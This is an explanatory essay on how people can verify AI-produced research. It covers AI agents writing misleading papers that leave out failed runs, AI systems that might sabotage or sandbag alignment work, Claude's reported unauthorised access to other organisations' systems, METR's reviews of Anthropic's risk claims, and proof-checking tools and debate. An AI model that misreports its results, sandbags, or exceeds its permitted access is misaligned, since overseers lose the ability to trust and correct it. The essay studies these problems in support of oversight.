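Someone who read only the first two write-ups would have believed that two AI systems had each invented a working training method. Careful referees might not have caught the problem, since Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. The write-ups left out the facts that made the results worthless. A mathematician can find a missing step in a proof because the proof doesn't work without it, but an experimental paper looks just as complete when its author leaves out nine of ten runs.

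The agents may have behaved differently in the two tests because the researchers asked for different things. In the first test, an agent could turn a failed idea into a paper with a negative result, while the second test required a higher score. The models and software also differed, so two tests are not enough to establish the reason. Fable 5's poor result may also partly reflect Anthropic's limits on the model, if Epoch AI used the public version.

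Other tests give a mixed picture of more recent models. In November, the evaluation group METR concluded that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models did Epoch AI's own work tasks to the standard it expects of an employee.

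### Can people judge safety research that AI has done?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. A mistake in it could lead a company to release a dangerous model that it believes is safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the problem of leaving this work to AI in a talk at Anthropic in April 2025 and in an essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

1. AI may improve so quickly that human researchers cannot work out in time how to keep it safe.
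2. AI systems that match the best human experts at alignment research could do the work much faster.
3. People would still have to decide which of the results to rely on.
4. If they cannot evaluate the results, honest mistakes will get through. An AI system with hidden aims of its own could also insert flaws on purpose, or hold back its best ideas.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks there is a real chance of doing this safely, and recommends starting with empirical research, where experiments give feedback. For example, to test a program that watches for sabotage, researchers can plant 100 acts of sabotage and count how many it catches. AI systems that do this kind of work well could then help people with conceptual questions, such as whether an argument for a model's safety holds.

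Some evidence from 2026 suggests that agents can do the measurable part. Kirgis and colleagues cite a project by Wen and colleagues in which agents worked on "weak-to-strong" training and outdid a limited human comparison. In this training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, much as people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong one would get 90% after training on correct answers. If it gets 80% after training on the weak model's answers, the method has recovered two thirds of the difference. The experimenters can calculate this score because they know the correct answers. People who supervise a system that knows more than they do won't have those answers, so a high score in the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for them.

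In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which developers build agents for empirical safety work and first confirm that the agents are not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that these agents could still produce safety assessments that are "compelling but catastrophically misleading", because much of alignment research consists of tasks that people find hard to supervise.

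This could happen without any dishonesty. Suppose agents write 100 safety assessments and 20 contain a serious error, but reviewers can recognise only ten of those errors. If the agents revise each assessment until the reviewers accept it, those ten errors will disappear and the other ten will remain. The reviewers will then find nothing wrong in any of the 100 assessments.

One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong added that this makes alignment research harder to automate than research on making AI more capable, because developers have to rely on human judgment to assess alignment and may not get a second chance after a failure, whereas they can measure capability by results such as revenue and try again. This somewhat overstates the difference, since Epoch AI's models were working on capability and still produced misleading results. But Epoch AI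 could correct those results by comparing scores, and a mistaken argument about safety may have no scores to check it against.

The two rejected papers are also relevant to this dispute. Both projects were empirical, but someone who knew the subject still had to judge whether the experiments answered the question, because an experiment can give a clear result without doing so. But the graders easily saw that both papers were poor, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that looks good.

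### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

Companies already publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and a few outside groups review these arguments. One section of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Other claims concern the safeguards that would limit the harm. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, even though the assessment is about Claude models.

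*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's judgment of this case. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's success in training the models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

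METR's agreement is weaker evidence about stronger models. If limited ability is the main reason for thinking the July models are safe, showing that a more capable model is safe will require a different argument.

METR worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, had no wider access, and described its review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public can read this conclusion but not the examples, so outside readers cannot judge whether METR gave them too much or too little weight. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made only minor changes and left its conclusions as they were.

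### More access and more secrets

Two weeks later METR published a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had seen far more for this one, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

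According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on missing evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

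METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain. Secrecy does the most harm when evidence is this ambiguous. Leeman and colleagues could challenge the A-Lab's discoveries because they had the X-ray patterns and could try other explanations, but nobody can do the same with Anthropic's data.

Anthropic announced new terms for third-party evaluation on 15 October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

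### Are the evaluators independent?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

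METR's record counters part of this criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A group that only wanted to please the company would not have written this, or the criticisms in October. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. A bank supervisor can use legal powers if a bank refuses to cooperate, while METR can only publish its objections, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

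Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose mistakes. In July Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search. A first scan of roughly 481 million records flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, finding the same four cases and no others as serious. A person reviewing one flagged record a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years.

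## Proposals for making expert checking go further

Mathematicians have a smaller backlog than the 9.2 million records that Claude reviewed for Anthropic, but few people to clear it. OpenAI released 722 papers on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three within days because of a misplaced minus sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. One algebraic topologist complained to the magazine that experts now had to either check everything or concede that all the conjectures had been proved, and that they lacked the resources to correct the record.

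Some proposals would have AI systems read proofs before experts do, so that experts see fewer wrong proofs or judge only the disputed step. Others would make authors do more of the work, or keep a record of the checking that people already do.

### AI models as first readers

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that screens proofs before experts review them. It limits the share of correct proofs that the filter may reject, for instance to 5%, and tries to reject as many wrong ones as possible within that limit. Rejecting a correct proof is the more serious error because nobody will look at it again and a discovery may be lost, while passing a wrong one wastes some of an expert's time.

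Their system, OSVERIFY, relies on the idea that it is easier to confirm an error than to find one. It works as follows.

1. A language model cuts the proof in half and then cuts each half in two. This gives it up to seven pieces to inspect: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters.
2. For each piece, the model reads the whole proof, concentrates on that piece and lists anything that might be wrong.
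3. A validator, which can be the same model, takes one suspected error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof, and repeats this judgment 16 times.
4. OSVERIFY gives the proof the score of its worst error. If the validator called one error serious in 14 of 16 judgments and the others less often, the score is 14/16, or 0.875. OSVERIFY rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

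It is acceptable for the model to flag too many suspected errors in step 2 because step 3 removes many of the false alarms. Nie and colleagues tested the idea on research problems from First Proof. The same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual suspected errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

They compared OSVERIFY with voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times. They chose two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate cases where the problem is too hard for the checker to solve reliably. The table gives the share of wrong solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones.

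| Method | Putnam (student competition) | Hard2Verify (solutions marked step by step by experts) | First Proof (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVERIFY | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVERIFY with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVERIFY | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

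OSVERIFY beats voting in every column, but it still accepts more than a third of the wrong research solutions. The figures also somewhat overstate performance, because Nie and colleagues set each threshold using the correct solutions in the test itself. Someone checking solutions to new problems would have to set the threshold on old problems, and it might not work as well on the new ones.

With stronger models, OSVERIFY found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after revision. OSVERIFY also found an error in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which number theorists had been trying to settle for more than 50 years. Human readers had missed the error, and so had other AI models in 12 rounds of review.

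A vague proof may be harder to filter out than a wrong one. Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton told Quanta Magazine that he could not point to a specific flaw in several of OpenAI's papers on black holes because they were too sketchy to count as proofs. OSVERIFY rejects a proof only after confirming an error, so a vague proof could pass unless the model treats a missing argument as an error.

### How much reading a filter saves

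Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 100 are correct, and a filter rejects 95% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The filter passes 45 wrong proofs and 95 correct ones, and the five correct proofs it rejects are never read. Experts then read 140 proofs instead of 1,000, about two thirds of them correct. At 12 hours per proof, roughly what First Proof's referees needed, the work falls from 12,000 hours to 1,680.

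No version of OSVERIFY reached 95% in the tests above. At 62.3%, the best First Proof result, about 339 wrong proofs would pass the filter and experts would read about 434 proofs in all. The filter would still save more than half of their time.

The result also depends on how many of the candidates are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are right, the 95% filter passes about 50 wrong proofs and nine or ten right ones, so five out of six proofs that reach an expert are wrong. If a company attempts harder problems, a larger share of the proofs that reach its experts will be wrong, even if its filter hasn't changed.

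### When author and checker share a blind spot

The calculation assumes that the filter catches every kind of error equally well. But the author and the checker may be the same model, or models trained on much the same text. If both treat a theorem as holding in every case when it holds in almost every case, the author will misuse it and the checker will miss the error.

Suppose 300 of the 900 wrong proofs fail because of mistakes of this kind. The filter passes all 300. It rejects 95% of the other 600, leaving 30, and again passes 95 right proofs. Experts now have 425 proofs to read, and only 22% of them are right. A test that used other authors' mistakes would still measure the filter's success rate as 95%.

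A second checker with the same blind spot hardly helps. Even if its other mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it removes nearly all of the 30 flawed proofs outside the blind spot but none of the 300 inside it, so experts still read about 392 proofs. An unrelated checker that catches 95% of every kind of error would leave about 107 proofs, 90 of them correct.

The mathematician Najib Idrissi already uses models this way. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent.

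Several tools can also misread a claim in the same way, and Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure to guard against this. They fix the list of claims before any tool runs, and each tool translates the original wording itself instead of copying another tool's version. An auditor then changes one assumption at a time and repeats the check. If a theorem is supposed to require an odd number and the check still passes without that condition, the check probably never used the condition.

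If a claim has two readings that could give different answers, the system checks both, but a person still has to review the readings and choose between them. In a trial on two claims, the system split an ambiguous claim into two readings, then proved one reading and refuted the other. The trial was too small to show how well the method would work on hundreds of papers.

### Masullo's 940-page draft

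AI readers had a better chance of spotting errors in a proof that no AI had helped write. On 20 November 2026, a few hours after Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a somewhat wider range of functions than Alpöge's proof covers. He had started the work 12 years earlier, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026).

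In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the draft closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft, and to announce it after enough people had read it. Alpöge's release changed the plan, and Vakil asked readers to check the draft quickly, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

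About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models (Torres). According to IANS (2026), he said these would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. A person reading 50 pages a day would have needed 19 days just to finish the draft.

Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps and had set aside a year to deal with them. It is unclear whether the reported problems were among these gaps or whether Masullo can fix them, so it would be unfair to conclude that the models outdid Conrad. The case does show how quickly AI models can point experts to doubtful passages in a very long proof. Masullo and the mathematicians who reported the problems still have to decide how serious the problems are.

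### Debate before a weaker judge

OSVERIFY's validator must be able to recognise a serious error. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for cases where the judge understands much less than the systems it is judging. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who wins.

Debate can narrow a long argument to one step. Suppose one system defends a proof of 10,000 steps and an opponent says the proof is wrong. The defender divides the proof into ten equal parts and states what each establishes. The opponent chooses one part to dispute, and the defender divides that part into ten. After four rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. That step will be correct if the proof is right, but it will be the error if the proof is wrong and the opponent knows where.

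Experiments give debate some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the debaters could quote but the judges had not read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Referees are usually in a different position, because they have the whole proof but lack the skill or time to follow it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw. Debate helped these judges on some tasks but not on others.

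### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An honest opponent in a debate may know that a proof is wrong without knowing where. Carlos Simpson had a counterexample to Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem but had not found the mistake in their argument. If the opponent has to guess which of ten parts to dispute in each of four rounds, the chance of reaching the one bad step is 1 in 10,000. The judge can't accept a complaint that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about every correct proof.

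A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can locate the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. The flaw may be hidden even from the system that wrote the argument, just as Voevodsky did not notice the mistake in his own lemma for years.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, without finding the flawed one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a claim the judge can check.

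If the estimator gives each of 10,000 steps a 99.99% chance of being right, and treats them as independent, the chance that all are right is about 37%. The estimator can therefore rate the conclusion as more likely wrong than right without naming a faulty step. To win, the prover has to identify a wrong estimate, which is difficult if the prover can't locate the flaw either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honesty can win under certain assumptions. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, and the judge has to be reliable about the small claims at the end. True conclusions also need "stable" arguments, in which slightly different estimates would not change the answer. A long proof that depends on every step looks like a poor fit. Few estimators could tell 99.99% from 99.999%, but in a proof of about 10,000 steps, that difference in each estimate raises the chance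 that the whole proof is right from 37% to 90%.

The method may work better for claims supported by several separate lines of evidence, such as the identity of a powder that chemists have examined with X-rays, neutrons and elemental measurements, because a wrong estimate for one measurement need not change the conclusion. But the result is a theorem about systems that debate well, and developers would still have to train such systems.

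### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

AI readers can reduce the experts' work after a result comes out. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce it beforehand by asking more of the people who announce results. A 16-person working group published it on 2 June 2026, after a conference at Leiden University and eight months of drafting.

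It mainly asks authors to be accountable. They should describe the AI systems and other tools they used in a separate section of the paper, cite earlier results precisely, and provide a formal proof where feasible. Only people should be listed as authors, and they should take full responsibility for the correctness of the argument and its citations. Referees should follow the publisher's rules on AI, disclose how they used AI, and stand by their recommendations.

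The declaration recommends that professional societies take the lead in writing journal policies on AI. These policies might require people to describe the central arguments an AI system found, or to arrange an outside review before submission. Results should still go through peer review, which press releases and blog posts cannot replace.

It asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet the same standards as other researchers and to let their staff speak openly about company policies. It also says that nobody should use mathematicians' work as training data without their consent, and that governments should consult experts before relying on company announcements.

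The International Mathematical Union, the Mathlib Initiative, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society and the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics endorsed the declaration. By late November it had 4,445 signatories. They include the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, according to The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

Even supporters of the recommendations had reservations. Gizmodo quotes Christoph Sorger, the Union's secretary general, as saying he does not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The institute described the recommendations as "intentionally modest". Michael Harris, a member of the working group, writes in Silicon Reckoner that decisions about who counts as an author are ultimately political, and that he reads the clause on human authorship that way.

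András Juhász of Oxford makes a broader criticism in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He doesn't name the Leiden Declaration, but he thinks many recent statements confuse mathematicians' fears for their jobs with the aims of mathematical research. He would protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but he wouldn't leave problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working. His criticism applies only partly to the declaration, since disclosure and careful citation would help readers whether a person or an AI solved the problem.

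A more practical objection is that nobody can enforce it. Four months after the declaration came out, OpenAI put its 722 papers in a public repository without sending them through peer review first. In response, the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians, called for a boycott of the company. Outside review before submission would also take time from the same few experts, unless a company trained or hired more of them.

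The rule on responsibility is also hard to apply. Alpöge had not mastered large parts of his proof when he released it. He could still take responsibility for the theorem's truth, because Lean's kernel had checked it, but he could not have answered a referee's detailed questions about the argument.

### Cohn's technical debt and Tao's separate system

Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the work they postpone when they release code that runs but will be hard to maintain. Henry Cohn, who did the work with Noam Elkies that Viazovska built on, applies the term to mathematics in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. He argues that mathematicians aim for understanding, and that answers alone are not enough even for people who only want to use them, because without understanding they can't work out which question to ask. Nie and colleagues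 cite his warning that releasing unverified AI solutions can irresponsibly leave a great deal of work to other researchers.

Four days before Cohn's post, 25 Fields medallists published a joint declaration about AI companies and mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted that the medallists had not consulted as widely as the Leiden group, but said the situation was too urgent to wait.

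The Decoder reports that Tao also thinks machine-made proofs often don't belong in ordinary journals, because they leave out how someone reached the proof. He compares training models to write publishable papers with adapting cars to streets built for pedestrians. He would build a separate system for machines alongside the human one. It could include large sets of problems whose solutions a proof assistant checks, and libraries of rough AI-written proofs that people gradually improve.

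The sets of problems would save experts the most time. Specialists would have to agree on each formal statement only once, and the kernel could then check thousands of attempted proofs. A library of rough proofs would keep unfinished work out of the journals, but somebody would still have to finish it, and few of the proofs would attract as many volunteers as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did.

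In late November Tao used harsher language on the podcast Hard Fork. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tao accused AI companies of treating proofs as a by-product of training and releasing them with minimal clean-up. He called for "Big Math", in which large teams of people and AI systems work together. Such teams could include people whose job is to check and explain proofs, which mathematicians now do mostly in their spare time or as a favour to a journal.

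### A shared record of who has checked what

Much checking is lost because nobody records it. A reader may verify a lemma before using it, and the next reader then repeats the work. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a public record that would attach each check to a specific claim in a specific version of a paper.

The record would also state how deep the check went, on a scale from 0 to 7. Noting that a paper is relevant to a topic is level 0, and summarizing its claims is level 1. Checking one step or citation is level 2, and auditing a substantial part of the proof or method is level 3. Levels 4 to 7 cover running the supplied code, reproducing the analysis, replicating the finding with new evidence, and using it successfully in later work. The scale would prevent thirty people who had read only the introduction from outweighing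 one who had gone through the proof.

Contributors would write down their judgment before seeing anyone else's. This is meant to prevent what happened with Voevodsky's lemma, when several seminars used a paper without finding the mistake. Contributors could publish under a pseudonym, but the organisers would verify their identities.

Zong and Zhang also suggest giving each possible check a priority, so that experts go where they are needed most. The priority is the product of several factors, including how uncertain the claim is, how much depends on it, how neglected it is and how well the expert fits, divided by the time the check would take. Suppose a famous theorem has an uncertainty of 0.05, a value of 10 and a neglectedness of 0.2, and checking it again would take 10 hours. The priority of that check is 0.05 × 10 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.01. An unread lemma that many papers use might have an uncertainty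 of 0.3, a value of 4 and a neglectedness of 1, and take six hours to check. Its priority is 0.2, or 20 times as high. These numbers are invented, and nobody yet knows how to measure most of the factors.

In a record of expert evaluations, the entry "no qualified evaluation recorded" might have warned mathematicians that the quasithin case of the classification of finite simple groups was unfinished. Such a record would also have shown that the nine mathematicians who signed the paper on the unit distance problem had not all checked the proof equally thoroughly.

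Zong and Zhang have not reported a trial of their proposal. They acknowledge that people could flood the record with worthless papers, and that even the label "unverified" might make a bad paper look respectable. In response, they propose admitting papers to the record without promising them any expert's attention.

Researchers may also hesitate to reveal what they are reading. In a passage that Willison quotes, Tao warns that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first, which gives people a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. A public note that an expert has just audited an obscure lemma could start such a rumour. The proposal allows contributors' names to be published later. Delaying the note itself would reduce this risk, but other readers would have to wait for the information.

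### Rules already in force

Publishers' rules so far mostly concern disclosure. Eigner and colleagues note that journals already require authors to state how they used AI. In 2023 the preprint site arXiv told authors to report significant use of text-generating AI in line with their field's standards. It also barred them from listing an AI system as an author and held them responsible for everything in the paper. Such rules have limits. Hsu disclosed his use of AI in his disputed paper on quantum mechanics, but readers still can't tell which steps the models checked.

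A rule that arXiv's computer science section adopted in October 2025 does more to limit the number of submissions. The section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write that moderators could not keep up. The rule does not apply to ordinary research papers, and it moves some of the work of checking from arXiv's moderators to referees elsewhere.

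Confidentiality rules can limit the use of AI first readers. Elsevier, which publishes *Physics Letters B*, told referees not to upload manuscripts to chatbots because this could expose unpublished work. A journal could avoid the problem by running a tool like OSVERIFY on its own computers. Anyone can already run such a tool on a public preprint, as Masullo's readers did.

Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom announced a new structure for his site of Erdős problems in October, after people had begun to treat the list as a scoreboard. He intended the change to draw attention to why results are true.
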